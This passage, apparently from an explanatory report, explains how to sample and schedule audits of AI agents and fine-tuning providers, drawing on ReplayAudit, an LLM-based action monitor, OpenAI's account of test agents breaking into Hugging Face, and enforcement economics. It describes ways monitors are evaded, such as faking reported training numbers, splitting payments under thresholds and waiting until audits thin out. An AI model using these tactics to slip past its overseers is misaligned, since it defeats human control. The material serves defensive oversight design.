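Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, applied this rule to services that fine-tune models for paying customers. At each training step, the provider records the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) and the size of the update to the model's parameters. It also records hashes of the complete training state and saves a snapshot every few steps, then seals all these records and snapshots before the draw.

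The auditor scores each training step using two numbers, the change in reported loss since the previous step and the size of the update. For each number, the auditor takes its distance from the run's median and divides by the typical distance, then adds the two results to get the score. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form the suspicious group and get four fifths of the checks. To check a step, the auditor replays the training from the last snapshot before it and compares the results with the records bit for bit. A high score makes a check more likely but does not count as a fault.

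The researchers first tested the whole procedure on a model with seven billion parameters. In a run of 100 steps, they planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw of ten steps included steps 35 and 51. The auditor's software passed seven steps, then stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of zero but the replay gave 0.085. The software caught the other two faults in separate tests aimed at steps 19 and 51.

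They then tested which faults the scores detect. At five steps in each of three 200-step runs, they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. The suspicious group contained nine of these 15 steps. In each of three other runs they skipped five updates, and the group contained only one of those 15 steps.

Scoring updates by their distance from the median worked poorly for skipped updates, even though their size is zero. This is probably because the learning rate shrank towards zero over each run, as is common in training, and normal updates shrank with it. The median would then be a medium-sized update, about as far from zero as from the large but normal updates at the start. Comparing each update with its neighbours might work much better.

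For the main comparison, Xia and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, once honestly and three times with planted faults. They calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of drawing a faulty step, then timed audits of the honest run using that many checks. An honest run never fails a check, so no audit could finish early.

| Planted fault | Faulty steps in the suspicious group | Checks needed, uniform | Checks needed, two groups | Median audit time, uniform | Median audit time, two groups |
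|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s (−49%) |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s (−67%) |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s (+38%) |

In the first row, the number of checks fell by 68%, but the time fell by only 49%. Each audit has to load the model, and each check has to restore a snapshot and usually replay five steps or fewer. If two checks need the same steps, the software replays them twice.

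This repetition also makes the savings look larger than they are. An audit of all 100 steps took 766 seconds because the software replayed 395 steps in total. At that speed, one continuous replay of the whole run would take roughly 195 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 uniform checks. For a run this short, the customer might as well replay the whole run. Sampling becomes worthwhile in long runs. If 5% of the steps in a run of 100,000 were faulty, 45 uniform checks would give the same 90% chance of finding at least one.

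The comparison has other limits. The researchers could choose the right number of checks only because they knew which steps were faulty, which a real auditor doesn't know. All the timings come from one honest run, so repeating them shows how much the time varies between draws but not between training runs. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider.

Bit-by-bit comparison requires the provider to train deterministically, which is slower. For the model with seven billion parameters, training took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the training texts. Almost all of the extra time came from the deterministic arithmetic, and the hashes and snapshots added less than 1%. The slowdown applies to every run, even if the auditor then checks only six steps.

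### Screening every action first

For AI agents, simple rules can replace the score. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a system that checks every action an agent is about to take against such rules. A rule matches either a risky action, such as a certain type of shell command, or a risky sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a language model reads the agent's recent history and judges the action before it happens. The system stops the agent after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones.

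The same language model also wrote the rules. It started with one rule covering every action that could change something or send information out. It then revised the rules and its own auditing instructions five times based on the system's mistakes. The researchers tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| What the auditing model reads | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Actions read per run | Tokens per run |
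|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions that match the first rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions that match the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and missed ten unsafe runs that full auditing caught. In five of these runs, no rule matched the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by the button's number instead of its label, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditing model read the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

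The detection rates are less reliable than they look. The auditing model was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose developer, Anthropic, blocks some requests that contain harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked request as a detection. Blocked requests account for 14 of the revised system's 59 detections, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a blocked request as an alarm is sensible in practice, but it depends on a filter that the auditor doesn't control. The false-alarm rate also varied widely, from 5.9% in the final test to 24.2% on another set of runs that the researchers had held back during the revisions.

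They also built two simulated systems of several agents. In one, an outside attacker tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a database destroyed. The rules reduced token use by 82% and 86%, and the system caught all ten attacks in each with no false alarms in ten harmless runs. Most of the savings came from the harmless runs containing almost nothing that could match a rule. With only ten attacks per system, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

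An action that matches no rule is never checked in this system. The auditor could fix this by also reading a random 5% of the other actions, which would add only about 0.3 readings per run to the present 2.33. The extra readings would rarely stop a particular attack, but over 1,000 runs the auditor would read about 290 actions that matched no rule and could see what kinds of faults the rules miss.

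If the screening model costs little enough to run, it can read every log. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Its monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning. For the most serious warnings, on-call staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the warning was a false alarm.

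OpenAI believes that its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. Reading everything also takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI has announced that it is devoting significantly more computing to this monitoring.

Sampling is still necessary when every segment is screened, because somebody has to decide which warnings to examine closely. Suppose ten of the 1,000 segments in the weekly log are faulty, and a screening model flags 72.8% of faulty segments and 5.9% of sound ones. It flags about seven faulty segments and 58 sound ones, which take a reviewer 11 hours to read. At the false-alarm rate of 24.2%, reading all the flagged segments would take about 41 hours, so the reviewer would have to sample from them. Either way, the model misses roughly three faulty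 segments, and nobody would read those unless the reviewer also opened some unflagged segments at random.

### Past conduct as a warning sign

An auditor can also check an operator more often after finding a fault. Economists became interested in this because most American firms seemed to comply with environmental regulations, even though inspections were rare and fines small. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets it out in full.

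The agency divides firms into an ordinary group and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm caught violating in the ordinary group moves to the target group and can return only after an inspection finds it complying. Firms in the target group therefore have two reasons to comply: avoiding the fine and the chance to return to the ordinary group.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a firm that cares about future weeks as much as the present one. Let c be what honesty costs it per week, F the fine in the target group and p the chance of a check there, and suppose there is no fine in the ordinary group. A firm that always cheats ends up in the target group for good and pays pF a week on average. A firm that cheats only in the ordinary group pays c during the share Z of weeks it spends in the target group, or cZ on average. It prefers to behave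 in the target group if

c ≤ pF/Z.

Suppose the purchasing firm could take a $1,000 kickback every week and would keep the money if caught, and the highest possible fine is $2,000. If the odds of a check were the same every week, the company would have to check half the weeks to get any honesty. Under Harrington's scheme, the company could check 5% of weeks in the ordinary group and 25% in the target group, and return the firm to the ordinary group after one in five clean checks. The firm would then be just willing to behave in the target group. It would spend half its time in each group, so the company would check 15% of weeks on average.

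However, the firm still takes a kickback every week it spends in the ordinary group. If the company wants honesty all the time, Z is 1 and the condition becomes c ≤ pF, the same as without groups. Friesen concludes that this holds in general, because a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the target group. Escalation therefore can't lower the deterrence threshold for misconduct the auditor wants to stop altogether.

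Friesen also shows that an agency aiming for partial compliance needs the fewest inspections if it moves firms into the target group at random and never inspects the ordinary group. Firms in the ordinary group will cheat anyway, so inspecting them wastes resources. This works only if compliance isn't too expensive compared with the maximum fine.

Escalation seems to matter in practice, though perhaps not exactly as the theory predicts. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of American air-pollution enforcement, in which repeat offenders face high fines and a special designation. They estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep the damage constant. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory for *An Experimental Study of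 Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. They found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attribute to participants' limited rationality. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation for the original puzzle, in which an agency tolerates some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere.

Harrington's scheme works even if all firms are identical. If some are more dishonest than others, the auditor can also use past faults to find them, just as the regulator in Gujarat knew which factories were likely to be dirtiest. For AI agents, this knowledge goes out of date quickly. A new version of the model may behave differently, and an operator with a bad record may return under a new name.

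### Schedules that adapt

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling*, trained a neural network to schedule audits of stored data, where each audit checks a random sample of blocks. After every audit, the network sets the wait before the next one (one to 14 time units) and the share of blocks to check (1% to 20%), based on the storage provider's reputation, past results and response times.

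In a simulation with 1,000 blocks, the network's schedule cost 83% less than checking 10% of blocks at every time unit. When blocks were damaged, its audits missed the damage 7.5% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the frequent checks. The miss rate is misleading, because frequent checks often happen when only about five blocks are damaged, and a sample of 100 will probably miss them. If the auditor waits until 25 are damaged, a sample of the same size has a more than 90% chance of finding at least one.

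A schedule can therefore lower its miss rate by letting the damage grow, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, the frequent checks detected damage after 2.0 time units on average and the network's schedule after 9.1. That delay may be acceptable for stored data with good backups, but it could be very expensive if an agent is sending a customer's money to the wrong account.

A malicious provider could also behave well until the audits become rare. The researchers recommend setting fixed limits on the interval between audits and returning to frequent checks whenever data are missing or look unlike the network's training data. An auditor of logs could also set a minimum share of segments to check.

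### Why some checks must stay random

Violators have a reason to avoid any signal that directs the checks. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider reports the numbers that determine the suspicious group. Xia and colleagues calculated the effect of the provider replacing the numbers at five faulty steps in a 200-step run with inconspicuous ones. None of these steps would then be in the suspicious group, and the auditor would need 92 checks for a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. A replay would expose the false numbers only if it covered one of those five steps.

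Even if violators can't falsify the records, they can learn which warning signs trigger a check. If an agent's operator notices that auditors always open segments with payments over $10,000, the operator can split a payment into smaller ones. Auditors will then check those segments only if they fall in the random part of the sample.

This can undo deterrence even when the signal makes detection more likely on average. In the weekly log, the two-group rule gives ordinary-looking segments a 1.04% chance of being checked. Deterring a $1,000 kickback with a $19,000 penalty requires a 5% chance. A firm that can disguise the kickback as a routine order therefore gains about $790 on average, even with 50 checks. To restore the 5% chance, the auditor has to check 48 segments in the second draw instead of ten, which brings the total to 88. The auditor should therefore add checks that follow a signal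 to the random checks needed for deterrence, rather than replace them.

Rounding can leave no checks for the random draw. The rule in *ReplayAudit* rounds up the number of checks on the suspicious group, so an auditor with four checks uses all of them there. With so few checks, it is safer to reserve at least one for the random draw first.

### Estimating the fault rate from unequal samples

The auditor may also want to know how many faults the whole log contains. A sample that favours suspicious segments exaggerates this number, unless the auditor corrects for the unequal chances of selection. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each fault found as 1/π faults, where π is the probability that the auditor would select the segment containing it.

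Suppose a program marks 200 of the 1,000 segments as suspicious. The auditor checks 40 of these and ten of the other 800. A suspicious segment has a selection probability of 20%, so each fault found there counts as five. An ordinary segment has a probability of 1.25%, so each fault found there counts as 80. If the auditor finds eight faults in the suspicious group and one among the ordinary segments, the estimate is

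8 × 5 + 1 × 80 = 120 faulty segments, or 12% of the log.

Without the correction, nine faults in 50 checks would suggest 18%.

The method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over all possible draws. For example, if each group contains 40 faulty segments, the auditor will find an average of 8 in the suspicious group and 0.5 in the ordinary group. The average estimate is then 8 × 5 + 0.5 × 80 = 80, the true total. This holds however good or bad the program's scores are, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of selection.

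A single estimate can still be far off. About 60% of the time, the auditor finds no fault among the ten ordinary segments checked and estimates around 40. Finding one fault there raises the estimate by 80. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 56 segments. With 25 checks in each group, the standard deviation falls to about 37, the same as for 50 uniform checks. The auditor then finds 6.25 faults on average, more than the four from a uniform sample but fewer than the 8.5 from the lopsided sample.

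If the auditor checks only suspicious segments, π is zero for all the others, and no weighting can correct for leaving them out. The estimate would be 40 on average, however many faults the ordinary segments contained. The same problem arises if the auditor picks segments by hand and can't say how likely each one was to be selected.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit run by the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS chooses most of the returns it audits because they look likely to understate the tax owed, but it also audits a random sample of about 15,000 a year. It uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a system that scores returns for risk. A system trained only on suspicious returns would learn little about kinds of evasion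 that nobody had suspected.

Random audits burden many honest taxpayers, so the researchers tested whether one sample could both bring in money and estimate total underpayment. They treated the returns from random audits between 2006 and 2014 as if they were the whole population. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of the total. Including even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias, though it didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

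Henderson and colleagues' own method sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection and corrects for the unequal chances with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It brought in about as much money as the other methods, but its unbiased estimates varied more from sample to sample. To limit this variation, the method can set a minimum selection probability for each group. In the log example, raising the minimum from 1.25% to 5% would reduce the weight of a fault found in an ordinary segment from 80 to 20, but would require 40 checks of ordinary segments instead of ten.

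## How should the sampling rate grow with the stakes?

An auditor can also vary the sampling rate with the stakes, meaning the harm an action can do if it is wrong. How steeply the rate should rise depends on whether the checks are meant to deter someone who weighs gains against penalties, limit the harm from faults that happen regardless of audits, or protect against an adversary who looks for whatever the auditor checks least.

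Suppose 900 of the 1,000 segments in the purchasing agent's weekly log each contain an action worth $10, such as an order for pens. Another 90 each contain one worth $1,000, and the remaining ten each contain one worth $50,000. For now, assume that the firm operating the agent can gain exactly what the company loses, as it would by diverting a payment to itself. Each check takes ten minutes and finds every fault in the segment it covers.

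### Rates that deter

The deterrence threshold, G/(G+R), applies to each segment separately. If the penalty is $100,000, the firm has to face a 33.3% chance of a check on a $50,000 action, but only 0.99% on a $1,000 action and 0.01% on a $10 action. An auditor who draws each segment at its own rate makes an average of

10 × 0.333 + 90 × 0.0099 + 900 × 0.0001 ≈ 4.3

checks a week, which take about 43 minutes. A single rate for the whole log would have to be high enough for the largest actions, so the auditor would need 333 checks, or 56 hours. With a penalty of only $10,000, separate rates require about 17 checks and a single rate requires 833.

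The required sampling rate rises more slowly than the gain. A $50,000 action offers 50 times as much as a $1,000 action, but needs only 34 times the sampling rate with the larger penalty and nine times with the smaller one. If reviewers recognise only half of all faults, the required rate for the largest actions is 167% with the $10,000 penalty, so even checking every action would not deter the firm from stealing $50,000.

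Few people would accept a $100,000 penalty for stealing $10. Reducing the penalty to $1,000 for the smallest actions raises their threshold to 0.99% and adds about nine checks a week. Penalties that rise with harm matter much more when the sample is uniform, because uniform sampling is a form of general enforcement. According to *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, if all enforcement targets single types of act, extreme sanctions are best for every act under a wide range of assumptions. An auditor who sets separate rates for small and large actions is closer to this case and can rely less on graded penalties.

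### Limiting the harm from accidents

Penalties don't affect a bug that is already in the software, so against such faults the auditor should simply prevent as much harm as possible with the available time. If f is the probability that a segment contains a fault, q the recognition rate, h the harm that finding the fault would prevent and c the cost of the check, each dollar spent on checking prevents an average of

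fqh/c

dollars of harm. The auditor starts with the segments where this is highest and works down the list.

If 1% of segments in each group are faulty, a check prevents $500 of harm on average in a large segment, $10 in a middle one and ten cents in a small one. Checking all ten large segments prevents $5,000 of the $5,990 in harm expected each week, while spreading ten checks evenly over the log prevents about $60. If a check costs $10, checking a middle segment just breaks even and checking a small one loses money.

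The largest actions aren't always the ones to check first. If a manager already approves every $50,000 order and this has reduced the fault rate to 0.01%, checking one of these orders prevents an average loss of only $5, and the auditor should start with the $1,000 segments. If a fault recurs until somebody notices it, the harm h includes the later occurrences, so a small mistake that the agent repeats every day can matter more than a larger one that happens once.

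### An adversary who picks the weakest spot

A hijacker who has taken over the agent faces no penalty and can choose the action that does the most damage. If a check can still recover the loss, a segment with potential harm h and probability p of being checked has a remaining exposure of h(1−p). An adversary who knows the sampling rates but not which segments will be drawn will attack where the exposure is highest. The auditor should therefore sample the segment with the highest exposure more often until its exposure equals the next highest, and then lower both together.

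With ten checks, the auditor starts with the ten large segments. Sampling them at a rate of 98% uses 9.8 checks and reduces their exposure from $50,000 to $1,000. The middle segments are then just as attractive to the adversary, so the auditor spreads the remaining 0.2 checks across both groups. Large segments are then checked with a probability of 98.0% and middle ones with 0.2%, which leaves an exposure of $998 in both groups. The small segments need no checks because an attack there can do only $10 of damage. A uniform sample of ten would leave an exposure of $49,500.

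Reducing the exposure further is slow because it requires checks on all 90 middle segments. Reducing it to $500 takes 55 checks, and reducing it to $100 takes 91.

| Value of the action | Number of segments | Deterrence, $100,000 penalty | Deterrence, $10,000 penalty | Accidents, ten checks | Adversary, ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 900 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 90 | 0.99% | 9.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
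| $50,000 | 10 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Average checks per week | | 4.3 | 17.4 | 10 | 10 |

The method for setting a sampling rate against an adversary comes from research on security games, which model how guards should divide their time among possible targets. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, wanted to help schedule US air marshals, who could cover only some of the roughly 29,000 flights a day. They note that flights shouldn't necessarily have equal weight in a random schedule, because some are at greater risk. In their model, the attacker observes how likely each target is to have a guard and attacks the one with the highest expected payoff. The targets that share this highest payoff form the attack set.

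Even ten marshals and 100 flights allow 17 trillion assignments. The researchers avoided listing them by describing a schedule only by each flight's probability of having a marshal, since the outcome of an attack depends only on whether the attacked flight has one. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) includes an algorithm that sorts targets by their value to the attacker, then finds how far down the list the guards should go by repeated halving. For the weekly log with ten checks, that is the first 100 segments.

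Kiekintveld and colleagues give an example in which an attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. The attacker breaks even when the chance of a guard is 75%, which is 30/(30+10), the deterrence threshold again. The two rules are in fact versions of one formula. If the auditor wants to leave a violator with an average profit of at most u from any segment, the rate for a segment with gain G has to be

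p = (G−u)/(G+R),

or zero if G is below u. Setting u to zero gives the deterrence threshold, and setting R to zero equalises the exposures. The formula also helps an auditor who has a penalty but too few checks to deter everything. With a $10,000 penalty and ten checks instead of the necessary 17, the lowest possible u is about $780. The auditor then checks 82% of large segments and 2% of middle ones.

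### When the harm exceeds the gain

The rules differ much more if violations harm the company more than they benefit the firm. Suppose the agent changes a database in the ten large segments. Skipping the backup saves the firm $500 of work but could cost the company $50,000.

Deterrence depends on the adversary's gain, so the threshold for these segments falls from 33.3% to 0.5% with the $100,000 penalty and from 83.3% to 4.8% with the $10,000 penalty. Both new rates are about half those for the $1,000 segments, although the potential harm is 50 times as large. An auditor who only wants to prevent accidents would still check all ten large segments. The rule for an adversary depends on the adversary's goal, since a thief would prefer to steal $1,000 but a saboteur working for a competitor would still choose the database.

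The auditor usually doesn't know which of these problems will occur, so can use the highest rate that any of them requires. With the $10,000 penalty, this means checking all ten large segments, 9.1% of the middle ones for deterrence and 0.1% of the small ones. These 19 checks take just over three hours. A reviewer with a whole day for the log could use the other 31 checks on a uniform sample of the remaining segments, which might reveal unexpected faults.

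### Splitting a large action into small ones

If large actions attract more checks, a violator may divide one into several smaller ones. Suppose the firm steals $50,000 as 50 payments of $1,000 in separate segments. The deterrence threshold leaves no advantage in this. Dividing a gain G into k equal parts reduces the rate for each part to (G/k)/(G/k+R), and the chance that all k parts escape is

1/(1+G/(kR))^k.

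Suppose the auditor checks each payment just often enough that stealing it alone would earn nothing on average. If a firm splits a theft of G across several payments and the penalty is R, Bernoulli's inequality shows that the chance of every payment escaping is never higher than 1/(1+G/R), the chance that a single theft of the whole amount escapes. With a $100,000 penalty, the auditor catches a single $50,000 theft 33.3% of the time. If the firm splits it into 50 equal payments, the auditor catches at least one 39.2% of the time. If one discovery makes the firm return everything and pay the penalty once, splitting turns an average profit of zero into an average loss of about $8,800.

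As with several kickbacks, this requires the auditor to trace the other payments after finding one. If the firm returns only the sampled payments and pays $100,000 once, it makes about $10,300 on average.

Fixed tiers are much easier to exploit. Suppose the auditor checks a third of actions above $10,000 and 1% of those between $100 and $10,000, and ignores anything smaller. If the firm takes the $50,000 in six payments of about $8,300, the chance of detection falls from 33% to 6%. If it makes 506 payments of just under $100, the chance is zero. If the auditor instead sampled at the deterrence threshold, each of the six payments would have a 7.7% chance of being checked, and the auditor would detect at least one 38% of the time.

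The rule for an adversary has the same weakness, because it leaves everything below the equalised exposure unchecked. With ten checks, that exposure is $998, so a hijacker could send 51 payments of $980 and none of them would be checked. The basic security game avoids this problem only by assuming that the adversary attacks a single target.

An auditor can make splitting harder by adding up related actions, such as all payments to one supplier within a month, before setting the rate. The firm could respond by using many suppliers, but each new supplier requires some work and leaves another trace in the firm's records. Smooth rates are a useful second defence, since the auditor may not recognise which payments belong together.

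### Sampling by the dollar

Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which makes the chance of selection proportional to value. The auditor adds up the amounts in a list of invoices, picks a random dollar from the first J dollars and then every Jth dollar after it, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for v dollars is selected with probability v/J, and any invoice for J dollars or more is always selected.

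The actions in the weekly log are worth $599,000 in total. To make ten checks, the auditor selects every 59,900th dollar. A large segment then has an 83% chance of being checked, a middle one 1.7% and a small one 0.02%. This method spreads the checks more evenly than the rule for an adversary does, and it gives every segment with a recorded value some chance of being checked.

Monetary-unit sampling can also deter violations if the interval J equals the penalty R. The sampling rate is then G/R, the deterrence threshold for gains that a violator keeps even when caught. With a $100,000 penalty, the auditor makes six checks a week on average, compared with 4.3 when the firm has to return its gains. The sampling rates in the two cases are nearly equal for small actions, but are 50% and 33.3% for the largest ones.

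Splitting the $50,000 into 50 payments of $1,000 can lower the chance of detection. If the payments are adjacent in the list, picking every 100,000th dollar still hits one of them half the time. If the auditor instead draws each payment independently with a 1% probability, the chance of finding at least one is 39.5%. This is enough to deter a firm that would have to return all the money if caught, but a firm that could keep the $50,000 even if caught, and would pay the penalty only once, would make about $10,500 on average.

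The method works well for finding amounts that are too high, which is often what worries an auditor checking a company's claimed assets. It works badly for amounts that are too low, because an invoice for $50,000 recorded as $50 has a thousandth of the chance of selection that it should have. Many of an agent's actions also have no price. If the agent opens a medical file, the auditor has to assign a value to that action, or the method will never select it.

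### Choosing the penalty along with the checks

So far, the penalty has been fixed, but *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor choose it along with the sampling rates. In its example, a hospital wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can inspect one of n record accesses, each with its own probability, and sets a single punishment level x between 0 and 1. It announces the probabilities and the punishment level in advance, and the employee then picks the most rewarding violation.

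In this model, the hospital doesn't automatically choose the harshest punishment, because setting a punishment of x costs it ax whether or not it catches anyone. Blocki and colleagues mention that high fines can create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. The purchasing agent's case involves the same tradeoff. Raising the penalty from $10,000 to $100,000 saves the company about 13 checks a week, or a little over two hours of a reviewer's time. If the firm charges more than that time is worth to take on the extra risk, the company should keep the lower penalty and do the extra checks.

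For any given punishment, a computer can quickly find the best inspection probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Finding the best punishment is harder, because the hospital's result can rise, fall and rise again as the punishment increases. A search that keeps halving the range of punishments may therefore settle on the wrong value.

Blocki and colleagues solve this by proving that the best policy has a simple structure. Apart from the access that the employee chooses to violate, the hospital either never inspects an access or inspects it just often enough to make it as attractive as the chosen one. This resembles the equalised exposures in a security game. After ranking the accesses by attractiveness, the algorithm only has to decide how far down the list to inspect. It therefore examines a limited number of cases and can get as close to the best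 policy as the user wants.

The later *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several inspectors who can't all check the same things. For instance, a manager may review only direct subordinates, and a finance specialist may be unable to judge a privacy violation. A set of sampling rates is feasible only if, for every group of inspectors, the rates for the accesses that nobody outside the group can check add up to no more than the number of checks the group can make.

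The number of reviewers who understand a segment can matter more than the total number of reviewers. If only one person understands the ten $50,000 segments and has time to check six of them, the average sampling rate for those segments can't exceed 60%, even if other reviewers have nothing to do. That would be enough for deterrence with the $100,000 penalty but not with the $10,000 penalty, which requires 83.3%.

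The number of these constraints can grow quickly with the number of inspectors, but it stays manageable in common cases, such as when each manager audits a separate team or when records fall into a few types. In a test with 200 targets and 100 inspectors, the constraints cut computing time from 234 minutes to 81. An auditor of a weekly log could probably use a rougher calculation, since Blocki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the inputs to such models with certainty.

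They also consider a separate punishment for each type of violation. At the optimum, the punishment for the violation that the employee actually chooses is zero, because the basic model assumes that some violation will happen and that punishing employees also harms the hospital. The hospital therefore uses punishments to deter the worse violations and steer the employee towards one it can tolerate. An auditor who wants to prevent all violations has to include the option of doing nothing, which the 2013 model can represent as an extra target with no gain and no penalty.

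### Auditing people's claims

Benefits offices face a related problem when applicants exaggerate their needs. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse this problem for a large population of applicants, who may be people or businesses. Each applicant belongs to one category but can claim another. The office announces how often it will audit claims for each category, and an audit always reveals a lie. If several patterns of lying are consistent with the applicants' incentives, the researchers assume the one worst for the office.

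Their audit rate for a claim k is

p(k) = (pay(k)−u)/pen(k),

where pay(k) is the payment, pen(k) is the full amount a caught liar loses, and u is what a liar can still expect to make. This is the same formula as for the purchasing agent, since the full amount corresponds to G+R.

Suppose an office pays $100, $200 or $300 a month, and a liar who is caught must return the payment and pay a $150 fine. An applicant entitled to $100 will tell the truth if lying yields less than that on average. The office therefore has to audit slightly more than 28.6% of $200 claims (100/350) and 44.4% of $300 claims (200/450). It doesn't need to audit $100 claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

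The office shouldn't set the rates exactly at these thresholds, because applicants would then be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Das and colleagues give an example with two categories in which the threshold is 25%. Just above it, everyone tells the truth and the office's result is close to 1.9. At exactly 25%, in the worst case, everyone in the lower category lies and the result is 0.25. There is no best policy in this example, because the office can always improve slightly by moving closer to 25% without reaching it. The researchers' algorithm finds a policy whose result is as close to the best possible as the user wants.

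Sometimes the best policy is to allow some lies. If almost everyone is entitled to the highest payment, the office may save money by letting the few others claim it too, because preventing their lies would require auditing many honest people. With a very small audit budget, everyone claiming the highest payment is also a stable outcome. The office then does best by spending all its audits on the highest claims, where it at least collects some penalties.

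Higher penalties never harm the office in this model and can help it, because the office can lower audit rates in proportion and save money. This is Becker's argument again, and it depends on audits being perfect and people being able to pay the penalties. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits for future work.

They also find that the office gains nothing by waiting to see how many people make each claim before it sets the rates, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments and no single applicant noticeably affects the totals. This suggests that an auditor of logs could do as well with a fixed table of rates as with one that changes every week, although a log from a single large operator doesn't meet the second condition.

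One simulation divided a continuous range of applicants into between two and 200 categories, with audit rates that rose with the claimed payment. Adding categories improved the result quickly at first, but made little difference once there was a moderate number. The payments and costs were invented, so the simulation doesn't show how many levels of stakes an auditor would need in practice, but it suggests that getting the rough order of the stakes right matters more than estimating them precisely.

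In another model, applicants move first and the office audits only when their claims look suspicious enough to justify the cost. *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) develops this model for programmes such as transit benefits for federal employees in Washington, where people fraudulently claimed at least $17 million in 2006. In equilibrium, applicants lie just rarely enough that an audit is never worthwhile, so the office audits nobody but still deters most fraud. The budget it needs is proportional to the size of the largest group of applicants who coordinate their lies.

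Human groups of this kind are usually small, so Jalota and colleagues conclude that a modest budget can be enough. A thousand copies of one AI agent might behave like a single very large group, because copies tend to act alike. The company would then need enough reviewers to check many copies at once, even if it rarely used those reviewers.

### Acts that nobody can undo

The rules for accidents and adversaries assume that finding a fault prevents or repairs the harm. A reviewer who finds a diverted payment may be able to recover the money, but can't recall a customer database that the agent has published. Checking an irreversible act afterwards prevents harm only if the fault would otherwise happen again.

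Suppose the ten large segments each have a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of irreversible harm, so the expected harm is $5,000 a week. Auditing all ten afterwards doesn't reduce that harm in the week when a fault first occurs. If a reviewer who recognises 80% of faults reads each action before the agent carries it out, the expected harm falls to $1,000.

Deterrence can still work when an act could cause a large loss, if whoever chooses it gains little. A low sampling rate and a $100,000 penalty can deter a firm from skipping a company's backup to save $500, even if the company could lose $10 million as a result. But if the firm could gain $10 million by selling the company's data, and would lose at most that gain plus $100,000 if caught, the sampling rate needed to deter it is 99%.

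Limited penalties also give the firm too little reason to be careful. Suppose a $200,000 test would eliminate a 10% chance that the agent causes $10 million of harm. The test prevents an average of $1 million of harm, but if the firm can lose at most $100,000, the test reduces its average loss by only $10,000. So the firm will skip the test even if it is certain to be caught after an accident. The company could require the test in the contract and refuse to run the agent without it.

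For these reasons, irreversible acts with high stakes have to be checked before they happen. Checking only a random share of them beforehand makes little sense as protection against accidents. When the acts are equally risky, each check prevents the same harm on average, so if one check is worth doing, all of them are. Whether a check is worth doing depends partly on the delay while the agent waits for approval. This delay may be tolerable for ten actions a week, but stopping the agent before all 1,000 would remove much of the reason for using it.

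The company can often avoid the delay by making an act reversible. A bank could hold large payments for a day, and a file system could keep deleted files for a month. Random sampling is then useful again, provided the auditor finishes the checks while the act can still be reversed. If the bank audits only on Mondays, the audit can't stop a payment made on Tuesday and released on Wednesday.

Actions that require prior approval still need a log audit. The agent might get approval for one command and then run another, so the reviewer should approve a hash of the exact command. A program can then check the entire log for any action in the high-stakes group that lacks a matching approval. This check doesn't show whether the reviewers read carefully before approving, so somebody still has to repeat a few of their reviews.

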